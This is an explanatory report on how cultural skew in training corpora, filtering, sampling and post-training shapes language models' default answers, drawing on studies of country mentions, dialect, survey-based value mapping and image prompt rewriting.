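# Cultural bias in AI training data and the perceived authority of model outputs

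## What do "cultural bias in training data" and "perceived authority" mean?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text in which some languages, countries and outlooks appear far more often than others. Cultural bias is the resulting skew in what the models write. Perceived authority is how much weight people give an answer because of where it comes from. Together they raise the concern that a user will ask an ordinary question, get one culture's answer, take it for the normal or sensible one, and afterwards write or think a little differently.

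An article in The Conversation describes such an answer from 2023. Given a story about a couple who dined in Madrid and left a four per cent tip, ChatGPT suggested that they were frugal, on a tight budget or unhappy with the service. That is a fair reading in North America, where diners usually add 15 to 25 per cent, but in Spain the norm is not to tip. ChatGPT assumed the North American custom without stating it, so a reader who shares the custom would see only common sense, and a reader who knew nothing about Spain would have had little reason to object. By early 2024 ChatGPT handled tipping correctly and cited the cultural difference. Nobody outside OpenAI, its developer, knows whether a newer model had learned more or the company had patched this one behaviour. ChatGPT still made a similar assumption about dinner times. Given a story about guests who arrived for dinner at 8:30 p.m., which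 didn't say when the hosts expected them, it offered reasons why they were late.

### Where a default comes from

A language model is a program that has learned the statistical patterns of text well enough to produce new text, one piece at a time. The body of text or images it learns from is its training corpus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers turn a corpus into a product. They first collect and filter the material. In pretraining, which supplies most of the model's information, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of its internal connections each time it predicts badly. In post-training, developers shape how the model responds to users by giving it example answers and rewarding the outputs that people, or other models, prefer.

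A model's default is the answer or assumption it produces when the user has named no culture or country. Both stages can skew it. In January 2023, 59 per cent of websites were in English, and much of that text came from the United States. Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) add in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* that developers' values also enter through their choice of data and the "guardrails" they build against harmful language. They also point out that although millions of people wrote the web, a model learns from it as a single stream of unattributed text, and its output is an authoritative "voice from nowhere". This makes a model's cultural bias harder for readers to allow for than that of a guidebook, which has an author and a place of publication.

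Distributional bias is a skew that results from unequal representation in the data, without anyone intending it. Deliberate promotion is an effort by a publisher, a state or a developer to make a model favour certain views. The Madrid answer looks like distributional bias.

### What researchers measure when they measure culture

Few researchers in this field define culture. In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) surveyed 90 papers and found that none attempted an explicit definition. The papers instead used two kinds of proxy. One specifies whose culture is being studied, usually by country or language, and the other specifies which part of it, such as food, kinship terms or values. A study of Indonesian festivals, for example, needs both kinds.

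Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, sort the possible contents of culture into what people make, what people do, and what people think or believe. Researchers who study beliefs often borrow questionnaires, above all the World Values Survey, which has tracked values in many countries for decades, and compare a model's answers with those of human respondents. Others study communication styles, such as how politely or directly a text makes a request, or artefacts, such as the dishes, clothes and festivals that appear when the prompt doesn't specify any. For example, the image generator DALL-E 3 drew pancakes, bacon and eggs when asked for a breakfast. Each method covers only part of culture, so a model that can name every festival in Bengal might still write condolence letters the way an American would.

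Choosing whose culture to measure causes more problems. In the larger and more recent survey *CultureMINE* (2026), 72.8 per cent of papers used language as the main proxy for culture and 22.2 per cent used a country or region. Language is an imprecise proxy. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) points out that a medical question in Spanish could come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires.

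Country is a better guide to measurement units and tipping customs, which tend to follow borders, than to values, which mostly do not. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) pooled 558 studies that used the best-known framework of cultural values, developed by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, and found that about 80 per cent of the variation lay within countries. With the other 20 per cent between countries, the typical distance of a country's average from the world average is only half the typical spread among its own citizens (√0.2 ÷ √0.8 = 0.5). If a country's average is that far above the world's on, say, deference to superiors, and values follow a bell curve, about three in ten of its people still fall below the world average.

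A national average can be accurate and yet describe few of the people it covers. It also hides groups that straddle borders, and Taras and colleagues suggest that it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions or social classes. Averages also become outdated. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) complain in *Culture is Not Trivia* that most tests are fixed collections of facts, while people keep renegotiating their culture. Country-level findings still have value, but when a study reports that a model "matches" the United States, it means the model matches an average in which many Americans would not recognise themselves.

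### Knowledge, default, adaptation and stereotype

A culturally biased model may lack information about a culture, assume a different culture unless told otherwise, fail to adjust when it has reason to, or adjust by stereotyping. A model can have some of these problems without having the others.

A model can know a local fact but not give it by default, as *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) shows. Pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. When the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green. They then tested seven models on questions that had one American and one local answer. They asked each question in English with "I live in" and the country's name in front, and in the local language with no country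 named. Models usually scored more than ten percentage points higher when the prompt named the country. The largest gap was 68 points, for a small model working in Bengali. A test that names the country therefore measures what a model knows, and will overstate how well it performs for users who seldom say where they live.

A model may be able to infer a user's culture and still fail to adapt its answers to it. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) wrote conversations that contained clues to the user's country, such as a thermometer bought from the French retailer Fnac, and ended each with a question about a picture that called for a unit of measurement. If asked, the models could identify the country about 80 per cent of the time after one clue and almost perfectly after two, but their choice of units improved much more slowly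 and still lagged after the second clue. The best models closed the gap when instructed to work out the user's background before answering, so they had the knowledge they needed but did not apply it unprompted.

The Madrid story belongs here as much as under defaults, because it named a Spanish city and the answer still followed North American norms. The story about late dinner guests is a purer example of a default because it gave no location.

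A model can stereotype more even as it adapts better. The usual way to adapt a model is cultural prompting, which means telling it to answer as, or for, a person from a named country or culture. Veselovsky and colleagues found that naming the country made the models' stories more alike and more stereotyped. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, found a similar effect for individuals when they gave models the age, education, continent and other details of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents and asked the models to predict each person's answers. With these details, GPT-5.1's predictions correlated slightly better with the real answers (0.61, up from 0.58), but they also tended to lose what set each person apart. For 81 per cent of the respondents, the prediction was closer to the typical answer of their demographic group than the respondent's own answers were; chance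 would give about 50 per cent.

Avoiding stereotypes does not prove cultural competence either. In *CCBENCH* (2026), a test built on health queries, models strongly resisted stereotyping but showed very little cultural sensitivity, as one would expect of a system that ignores culture altogether. Stereotypes may also remain in a model even when its writing shows few of them. Liu and colleagues found that human judges rated social norms written by GPT-4 as less stereotyped than those written by people. But when the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate the statement "It is bad to work all of the time" as a Chinese person would, it mostly predicted disagreement, while actual Chinese annotators agreed moderately.

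### Authority, reliability, trust and influence

Philosophers call one person an epistemic authority for another when the first is better placed to know about some subject. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the main disagreement about the term. Objectivist accounts require the authority to really be better placed, while subjectivist accounts require only that the other person believes so. "Perceived authority" is used here in the subjectivist sense, to mean the degree to which people treat an output as deserving belief or obedience because of where it comes from, whether or not it is reliable.

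Perceived authority can match a source's actual reliability, as it does when people rightly defer to a calculator. A chatbot, however, uses the same fluent prose for questions on which it is reliable and questions on which it isn't. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that the form of the language encourages users to rely on the text without checking it. The International AI Safety Report calls the tendency to trust AI outputs without enough scrutiny "automation bias". Lange proposes that users should hold back from deferring when a question lies outside the domain in which a system has proved itself, or when there is evidence of systematic bias. Both conditions can apply to a model's cultural defaults. A user who has seen a chatbot do well on tax forms or Python code may well trust it on table manners in Madrid, although that record is not evidence that it is reliable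 there.

Stated trust is a poor measure of perceived authority. In the interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students rated human experts as more trustworthy than AI but relied on AI more, because it was always available and they could ask it questions anonymously and without embarrassment. Reliance does not measure authority either, since a student may use a chatbot at midnight because the professor is asleep, not because the chatbot seems more authoritative.

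Influence is the broadest of these ideas. A text can change a reader's mind through a good argument, through repetition, or because accepting a suggested sentence is less work than writing one. Perceived authority plays a part only when readers are influenced by where they think the text comes from. Researchers can test for this with source labels, which tell readers that a message comes from an AI, an expert or another person. They keep the text the same, change the label and see whether belief changes. If it does not, the text may still have been persuasive, but perceived authority was not the reason.

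### Two kinds of norm

"Normal" is ambiguous here. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes descriptive norms, which concern what most people do, from injunctive norms, which concern what people approve of or think one ought to do. For example, "Most diners in this city leave 15 per cent" expresses a descriptive norm, while "It is mean to leave less" expresses an injunctive one. The Madrid answer implied a descriptive norm and hinted at an injunctive one.

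What people think is common can conflict with what they think is right. Cialdini and colleagues put handbills under the windscreen wipers of cars in a parking garage and observed whether 139 returning drivers littered. Littering was widely disapproved of throughout, yet 41 per cent dropped the handbill when the floor was already covered in litter, against 11 per cent when it was clean. The difference was larger when an accomplice had just drawn attention to the floor by dropping a handbill there (54 against 6 per cent) than when the accomplice simply walked past (32 against 14). Drivers tended to do what others seemed to have done, especially when something drew their attention to it. A model's answer could similarly give readers an impression of what distant strangers do. A study testing this would have to ask readers separately what they think is common and what they think is right.

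### The chain from corpus to belief

The worry is that a skewed corpus produces a skewed default, a user accepts it, and the user's text or belief changes as a result. Some of the changed text may then enter the corpora of later models. If this happens to many people at once, it could lead to homogenisation, in which different people or groups write or think more alike.

Each link between training data and a user's beliefs needs its own evidence. A model's defaults can be hard to predict from its corpus. When Miao and colleagues asked models for the user's country without giving any clues, the models mostly refused to guess, and the country they named most often was the United States. Yet the same models overwhelmingly answered in metric units, which Americans do not use. The choice of units did not simply follow word counts either. In a search of large web corpora, imperial units were about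 as common as metric ones for size and clearly more common for speed. A user may also see a skewed default and ignore it, or accept a model's phrasing in an email without changing any opinions. Even if a user's beliefs do shift, a change measured an hour after reading may be gone in a month.

The return of changed text to later training data is the hardest link to observe. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) offers a theory of it. Repeatedly reusing a finite body of text removes rare forms by chance, even when nobody prefers the common ones, and the choices of editors, ranking systems and data filters then give this drift a direction. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) reports sudden, lasting drops in diversity after new GPT versions came out, and presents them as the first real-world evidence that models and users reinforce each other's beliefs. The timing fits, but the drops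 could also reflect changes in who used the new versions and what for. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that the full loop, in which AI systems homogenise human output and are then trained on it, remains unstudied. It adds that filtering out machine-written text and keeping archives from before chatbots, the usual remedies, would not solve this problem because neither makes people's current writing independent of the models they use.

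## How does an imbalance in training text become a model's default answer?

Most of the text in a training corpus comes from the web, much of it through Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies part of the web every month and gives the copies away. Its October 2026 archive contains 2.16 billion pages. Developers filter such archives, train a model to predict the text, train it again on example answers and ratings, and build a product around the result. A cultural skew can enter or grow at each step, but the common explanation, that models are Western because the web is, accounts only for the skew in the web text.

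### What the archives contain

*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) compares each language's share of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive with its number of speakers. English made up 44.8 per cent of the archive, Russian and German about 6 per cent each, and Japanese and Chinese about 5 per cent each. Hindi, with some 609 million speakers, made up 0.19 per cent, and Hausa, with 94 million, made up 0.003 per cent. Per speaker, the archive holds about 130 times as much Japanese as Hindi, and about 40 per cent more Japanese than English. It therefore over-represents Japan and much of Europe as well as the English-speaking countries, mainly at the expense of South Asia and Africa.

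Part of this skew may come from how the archive samples the web. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5 per cent of websites in August 2026, close to the archive's figure. But *www state of multilingualism*, from the online language diversity observatory OBDILCI, counts pages instead of sites and puts English at only 20 per cent, Chinese at 19 and Hindi at 3.8. If OBDILCI is right, the archive has more than twice the web's share of English and a twentieth of its share of Hindi. Common Crawl acknowledges that it over-represents English, and in December 2024 it began asking speakers of other languages for help.

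Language shares are an imperfect guide to whose lives the text describes. Tagalog, one of the main languages of the Philippines, makes up 0.010 per cent of Common Crawl. *M-GATE* (2026) attributes this small share to the dominance of English on the Philippine internet. Filipinos who write in English are in the corpus, but a count by language doesn't show which English text is theirs. A count by country has gaps too. Common Crawl can assign many web addresses to a region by their endings, but not those with generic endings such as .com or .net. Its figures show that about 55 per cent of page addresses in an early 2025 crawl had generic endings.

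Spelling gives a rough measure of the imbalance in English training text. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms for *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* and counted them in six corpora. Among the spelling pairs, the American form had an average share of 73 per cent in Wikipedia, 75 per cent in C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl, and 87 per cent in a collection of books. The British form's share includes text from India, Nigeria, Australia and other countries that use British conventions, as well as from Britain.

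### How selection changes the shares

Raw web pages include spam and abuse, so developers filter them. The filters for C4, a dataset Google released in 2019, included lists of banned websites and dictionaries of offensive words. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), the English part of C4 leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news outlets such as the New York Times. A filter that favours clean, well-formed prose can also favour the institutions that publish most of it, even if its rules don't mention any country.

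The multilingual version of C4 nominally covers 101 languages. It contains 2.7 trillion tokens of English (a token is a word or part of one) but only 600,000 tokens of Javanese, a language with tens of millions of speakers. That is 4.5 million English tokens for each Javanese token, and the Javanese text is about as long as a handful of novels. Text in the smaller languages is also noisier, so the gap in usable text is even wider.

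Developers then decide how much of each source to use, and in the cases on record they chose far more English than the web archive contains. Nayeem and Rafiei cite shares of about 93 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 90 per cent for Meta's Llama 2. Most developers do not publish such figures, so *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates them by having each model generate 100,000 stretches of text and identifying the languages. The estimated share of English was much higher than in Common Crawl. The method assumes that a model's spontaneous output mirrors its training text, which the researchers could check only against the few models with published figures, such as Llama 2. The datasets that developers share also favour English. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) finds that English-only material makes up 57 per cent of the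 data on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing it. English accounts for 42 per cent of pages in Common Crawl and 18.5 per cent of the world's speakers.

Adding training text in a language does not reliably bring a model's answers closer to the values of the people who speak it. *Multilingual != Multicultural* compared models' answers with survey data on values across Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, and found no consistent relationship between how well a model handled a language and how closely its answers matched the population's views.

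### From frequencies to a single answer

Suppose that in the corpus the sentence "For breakfast they had..." continues with "toast" 50 per cent of the time, "rice" 30 per cent and "beans" 20 per cent. (The numbers are invented.) In pretraining, the model's penalty for each prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. A model that matches the corpus, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, has an average penalty of 1.03. A model with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 averages 1.26, because it gives rice and beans too little probability. Matching the frequencies gives the lowest possible average penalty, so pretraining by itself does not reward a model for exaggerating a majority.

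The exaggeration can come when the model has to write something. If the software always picks the likeliest word, every user gets toast, and a habit with half the corpus behind it has all of the output. Most products instead draw a word at random, but they often sharpen the odds first with a setting called temperature, T. The new probability of continuation i is

q_i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the formula squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which sum to 0.38, so toast rises to 65.8 per cent while rice falls to 23.7 and beans to 10.5. Toast goes from 2.5 to 6.25 times as likely as beans. As T approaches zero, the probability of picking toast approaches one.

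How far a model exaggerates the majority in its training text depends on the product and the subject. In dialect, Nayeem and Rafiei found little sign of exaggeration. They asked ten models for short answers in English, without specifying a variety, and used a classifier that had sorted British and American news passages with 93 per cent accuracy. It labelled between 66 and 79 per cent of the answers American, similar to the 72 to 80 per cent of text it had labelled American in the six corpora. The default was still hard to shift. When the researchers asked for British English, between 42 and 51 per cent of the answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to encyclopaedic questions were still labelled American.

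Nayeem and Rafiei found that the skew can also come from the tokeniser, the component that cuts text into tokens before a model processes it. Most tokenisers cut American forms into fewer pieces than British ones, and developers often borrow tokenisers from each other. StableLM 2, a model from a British company, cuts every word in the test list exactly as GPT-4 does, and the classifier labelled about three-quarters of its answers American.

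### What post-training changes

After pretraining, a model can continue text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict example answers. The method is the same as in pretraining, but the corpus is much smaller and somebody has chosen its contents, so whatever the examples have in common can become the model's habit. Nayeem and Rafiei examined 21 public post-training datasets and found that American forms outnumbered British ones in all of them, with shares from 65 to 90 per cent.

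Developers then reward the answers that people, or other models, prefer. In the standard version of this step, the developer seeks the highest average reward but also charges the model for moving away from its earlier probabilities. The ideal solution is

new p_i = p_i × exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j p_j × exp(r_j/β)

or, in words, the new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(reward/β). Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and β sets the price of change, so that a small β allows large shifts. Suppose that raters give toast a reward of 1 and the others 0. With β = 1, toast goes from 50 to 73 per cent, and with β = 0.5 to 88 per cent. If the product then samples at T = 0.5, toast reaches 99 per cent. Nobody in this example needs to think that toast is the proper breakfast. It is enough that answers about toast seem slightly clearer or more familiar to the people rating them.

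If raters reward beans instead, again with β = 0.5, the same formula raises the share of beans from 20 to 65 per cent. Beans become the default, although they were the least common in the corpus. Post-training can therefore strengthen, weaken or replace the corpus's majority, and which of these happens has to be measured.

### The Japanese surprise

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues wrote 31,680 questions, 1,320 in each of 24 languages, on topics from religion and etiquette to video games. None named a country. A typical question was "What sacred texts are studied (in region/place)?", which left the model to choose the place. The researchers put the questions to eight models, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, and used another model to extract the countries from the answers.

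About two-thirds of the answers referred to a country where the language of the question is official. The share was 31 per cent in English but 83 per cent in Assamese, a language of north-east India. Among other countries, Japan came first with an average of 577 mentions per language, compared with 414 for the United States, 197 for India, 92 for Germany and 33 for Russia. In English, Japan appeared in 2,893 of 10,560 answers and the United States in 2,028.

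Corpus size helps explain how varied the answers are. The models tended to mention more countries in languages with more text in Common Crawl, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Averaged over the eight models, the answers covered 157 countries and regions in English and 38 in Amharic. But corpus size does not explain Japan's lead, since German and Russian both have more text in Common Crawl than Japanese. The number of Japanese pages is also a poor measure of how often people write about Japan in English, which could matter more.

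To find out when the preference arises, the researchers compared eight open models before and after post-training, in English only. Japan's share of usable answers rose from about 14 to 26 per cent, while the United States' share fell from 28 to 26, so post-training seems to have brought Japan level with a country that was already prominent. Raw counts of mentions rose for both countries, but they are not a fair comparison because the untuned models failed to give a usable answer to 243 of the 1,320 questions on average, against 13 for the finished models.

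The most detailed evidence comes from OLMo, a family of models whose developer, the research institute Ai2, also releases versions saved between training stages. The table shows the percentage of usable answers that mentioned each country, calculated from counts by Fernandez de Landa and colleagues. An answer could mention several countries.

| Model | Country | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | Finished model |
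|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7B | Japan | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| | United States | 8 | 49 | 45 |
| OLMo 2, 32B | Japan | 5 | 28 | 17 |
| | United States | 19 | 30 | 29 |
| OLMo 3, 7B | Japan | 5 | 32 | 37 |
| | United States | 26 | 17 | 13 |
| OLMo 3, 7B Think | Japan | 5 | 37 | 34 |
| | United States | 26 | 17 | 26 |

Most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning. Later training usually altered the shares much less, although in OLMo 3 7B Think it returned the United States to its original 26 per cent. The example answers are therefore a better candidate for the main explanation than the reward formula, although the researchers did not trace the effect to particular examples. After pretraining, all the models mentioned Japan in about 5 per cent of usable answers. By the end of training, the smaller OLMo 2 named the United States more than three times as often as Japan, while the standard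 OLMo 3 did roughly the reverse.

Something similar appears in Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Post-training raised the number of answers mentioning China in all three Qwen models the researchers compared, in one case from 32 to 310. It lowered that number in the five models from Western companies. The counts cannot show whether anyone intended this.

The comparison between stages has a weakness, because untuned models need a different kind of prompt. The researchers gave them a few worked examples that named other countries, which may have influenced the models' choices. Three finished OLMo models still favoured Japan and the United States when given the same prompt, so the prompt is unlikely to account for all of the tilt.

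### Why other tests find America

Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, wrote 44 factual questions whose answers depend on the country, such as "What is the emergency phone number?", and put them to 32 models in 12 languages. In the 11 languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50 per cent of responses, although it was correct for only 26 per cent of the question-and-country pairs in the data. One model, asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, gave the date for the US Constitution.

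Such outright replacement was fairly rare, at 6.5 per cent of responses. More often (17.5 per cent), the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one. For example, when asked in Korean about phone codes, it gave the code for the United States as well as Korea's. The headline figure therefore counts both a serious error and a mostly harmless addition, though even the addition presents America as the natural point of comparison.

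Mor-Lan and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training, giving both versions the same neutral examples, which avoids the weakness in the Japanese study. After post-training, every model family leaned more towards America, but models also treated countries that share a language, such as Spain and Bolivia, more equally. Both changes went with a tendency to list several possible countries instead of naming only one, and the United States is disproportionately often among those listed.

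The type of question largely explains why the two studies differ. Mor-Lan and colleagues found an excess of American answers of only 7 percentage points on leisure and culture, against 23 to 30 points on language, government and infrastructure. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues asked almost entirely about culture, and in a form that invited the model to choose an interesting place. The United States leads again when researchers ask for things instead of customs. Kumar and Mhatre (2025), in *UnWEIRDing LLM Entity Recommendations*, asked models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for three examples each of 44 sorts of thing, such as people, products and buildings. The United States appeared in 348 responses and Britain, in second place, in 158.

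Writers may often hold Japan up as an example of a distinctive culture while leaving America as the unstated setting, which would fit all three results. If so, counting how often a country appears in answers can mislead, because a country treated as the norm may be named less often than one treated as exotic.

### Layers the user does not see

Linguists call a category unmarked when speakers feel no need to state it. For instance, people say "nurse" and "male nurse", but seldom "female nurse". In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) used this idea to study a step in which a language model rewrites the user's request, usually adding detail, before the system generates an image. Users typically cannot turn this step off, and the ordinary web interfaces do not show them the new wording.

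The WORLDVIEW test starts from 280 everyday scenes, such as "a living room". Each scene appears once in English with no country named, and again for 31 combinations of place and language, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. This makes 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. The researchers collected the rewritten prompts from DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5, and measured how much each differed in meaning from the rewritten prompt for the same scene with no country, where zero means no difference. The United States had the lowest average difference in all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31, followed by Britain at 0.24 to 0.35. Finland, in Finnish, reached 0.47.

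Language could account for part of this ranking, since both the baseline prompts and the American ones were in English. It can't explain the gap between the United States and Britain, but that gap is small. A high score isn't a fault, because a living room in Finland ought to look different from one in Texas. The details added in rewriting are more telling than the scores. The rewriting put words such as "alpine", "chalet" and "snow" into nearly every prompt for Switzerland, whatever its subject. It added snow and birch trees to prompts for Finland, even in scenes about advertising and politics, and it added pyramids to prompts for Egypt and sombreros and cactuses to those for Mexico.

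Urman and colleagues then tested whether the rewriting caused the stereotypes in the pictures. They gave the original and rewritten prompts to two open image models that have no rewriting step. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of Australia, and pubs and cobblestones of Britain, only with the rewritten prompts. India was a partial exception, because the models produced bindis and dhotis from the original prompts too. The experiment covered four English-speaking settings and one system's rewriting step, with a smaller follow-up on Switzerland, so the causal claim is firm for those cases and only likely for others. In the cases tested, the results show that a company could retrain its image model on perfectly balanced pictures and still produce stereotyped images because of the prompt rewriting.

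The social scene in these pictures may change much less than the props. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (November 2026) tested six image systems, including any rewriting steps they had. It reports that changing the prompt's language or naming a different place mostly didn't change the direction of the values the pictures implied. For example, when asked for a family setting the rules of the home, all six systems drew parents sitting alongside their children, which the researchers read as a sign of a relatively equal relationship.

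### One unsigned voice

Someone who searches the web for breakfast customs can see that a food blog comes from Leeds and could decide that it is a poor guide to breakfast in Manila. A chatbot that answers from its training doesn't show where its information came from.

Liu and colleagues trace this "voice from nowhere" to pretraining on text without attribution, and the later steps strengthen it. Pretraining scores a model only on how well it predicts the next word, so information about who wrote a passage is useful only when it improves that prediction. The model does pick up regional habits this way, which is why asking for British English has some effect, but pretraining doesn't require it to report which region a sentence came from. Sampling then discards the alternatives, so a reader who sees "toast" cannot tell whether the model gave it a probability of 50 or 99 per cent. Finally, post-training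 gives every answer the same helpful tone.

Blending many authors into one voice should make the result somewhat bland, and Liu and colleagues found a modest effect of this kind. They asked GPT-4 and people from China, India, Iran and the United States to write down the social norms at work in the plots of films from those countries. Other people from each country rated GPT-4's norms about as accurate as the human-written ones, but 0.2 to 0.3 points less specific to their culture on a five-point scale. GPT-4 still leaned toward an American view. When it judged norms without being told whose view to take, its ratings were closest to those it gave when answering as an American and furthest from those it gave when answering as a Chinese person.

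Encyclopaedia articles, like chatbot answers, are often unsigned, but an encyclopaedia has editors and a published policy, and readers can compare it with a rival. A chatbot also has a publisher, and the OLMo results suggest that the publisher's choice of example answers can influence which country a model names more than web text does. Readers seldom see those examples, and outsiders could tell when OLMo's answers shifted during training only because Ai2 releases intermediate versions of its models.

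## Whose values and customs do current models express?

Survey questionnaires test whose values a model expresses more directly than counts of how often it mentions a country, which are a poor guide. A model could mention Japanese festivals often and still answer questions about divorce or obedience much as a Swede would.

### The survey map

The best-known study of this kind is *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* by Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), who later extended it to GPT-4o. They combined the World Values Survey with the European Values Study, which gave them 393,536 responses from 112 countries and territories. They used ten questions from these surveys, covering happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, the country's most important goals and the qualities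 children should learn at home.

Tao and colleagues reduced the ten answers to two scores with principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding the weighted combinations of answers that vary most between people. The first score runs from survival values, which prioritise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include gender equality, environmental protection and tolerance of foreigners and of different sexual orientations. The second runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family and authority, to secular values. A country's position on the map is the average of its respondents' scores. The two scores capture 39 per cent of the variation in the answers, so countries close together on the map can still differ considerably in their answers.

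The researchers then put the same ten questions to five OpenAI models. They told each model that it was "an average human being" and that it could reply only with a number or a letter. They set the temperature to zero, so that the model gave its likeliest answer. For all but GPT-3 they repeated the exercise with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen", and averaged the results. The models' answers went through the same weighting as the human ones, and a final step converted the two raw scores, PC1 and PC2, into map coordinates:

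x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

The distance between a model and a country is the length of the straight line between them on the map. In an invented example, a model has a raw score of 1 on both dimensions and a country has 0 on both. The model is then at (2.19, 1.60) and the country at (0.38, −0.01), so the distance is √(1.81² + 1.61²) = 2.42. By coincidence, this was also GPT-4o's average distance from the 107 countries and territories on the map.

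| Model | Nearest | Farthest | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden (0.24) | Jordan (5.14) | 3.35 |
| GPT-4 | Australia (0.86) | Jordan (4.19) | 2.69 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands (0.21) | Jordan (4.34) | 2.71 |
| GPT-4o | Finland (0.20) | Jordan (4.10) | 2.42 |

The models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries and farthest from those of African and Islamic ones. All five models leaned towards self-expression. They differed more in how traditional or secular their values were, with no trend over time. The oldest model, GPT-3 (2020), had an average distance of 2.39, about the same as the newest, GPT-4o (2024).

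An average human being should be near the middle of the map, and Finland is not. GPT-4o's training may have given it an inaccurate representation of the average person, which would be an error about a descriptive norm. Or the instruction may have had little effect, so that GPT-4o gave the answers its training had made most likely. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. It also leaves out Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, where at least one of the ten questions had no valid answers. All five have Muslim majorities, so including them would probably have made the models look less representative.

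### Newer models and European respondents

The OpenAI models on the map are now old. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) tested ten more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Large. They used the 2023–24 round of the European Social Survey, which covers 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They chose this survey partly because the World Values Survey and its published results are probably in the models' training data. They asked each model 47 of the survey's questions on values and opinions 20 times, in English and without naming a country. They took each model's most common answer to each question and dropped eight questions that some models never answered.

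They then compared each model with each respondent. To score a question, they divided the gap between the two answers by the number of options and subtracted the result from one. If a person chooses 2 on a six-point scale and the model chooses 5, the score is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Swedes had the highest average scores across the ten models and Bulgarians the lowest. Other Scandinavian and central European countries were also near the top, and several Balkan and Baltic countries were near the bottom. The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria was 0.09, or about half a step on a six-point scale. That is modest, but one would expect smaller differences within Europe than between Finland and Jordan.

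This scoring favors models that choose the middle answer. On a five-point scale, the middle is at most two steps from anyone's answer, so it never scores below 0.6, whereas an answer at either end can score 0.2. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large often chose the middle and had the two highest average scores (0.75 and 0.71), so their high scores don't show that they represent Europeans best. Comparing countries within the same model is safer, and Wightman and colleagues found that differences in how readily people choose extreme answers did not explain the main pattern.

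### How well models know named countries

Models do much better when the question names a country. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash to estimate how adults in 40 countries would answer the map's ten questions. This tests what the models know about named societies, and says little about their defaults. For most questions the models had to estimate the share of the population choosing each option, and the researchers averaged ten attempts. They then placed the estimates on a simplified version of the map, where the average country lies 0.40 from the centre. (Distances on this map are not comparable with those of Tao and colleagues.)

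The average error was 0.15 for Gemini, 0.18 for Claude, 0.19 for GPT and 0.24 for Qwen. The models were most accurate about Iran, with an average error of 0.09, and least accurate about Thailand, with 0.40. The next largest errors were for South Korea, Japan and Taiwan. A shortage of text probably doesn't explain these errors, since most of these countries' languages are well represented on the web. The models did poorly on Japan even though the counts of country names showed that models mention it often, so frequent mentions evidently don't guarantee an accurate picture of what a country's people value.

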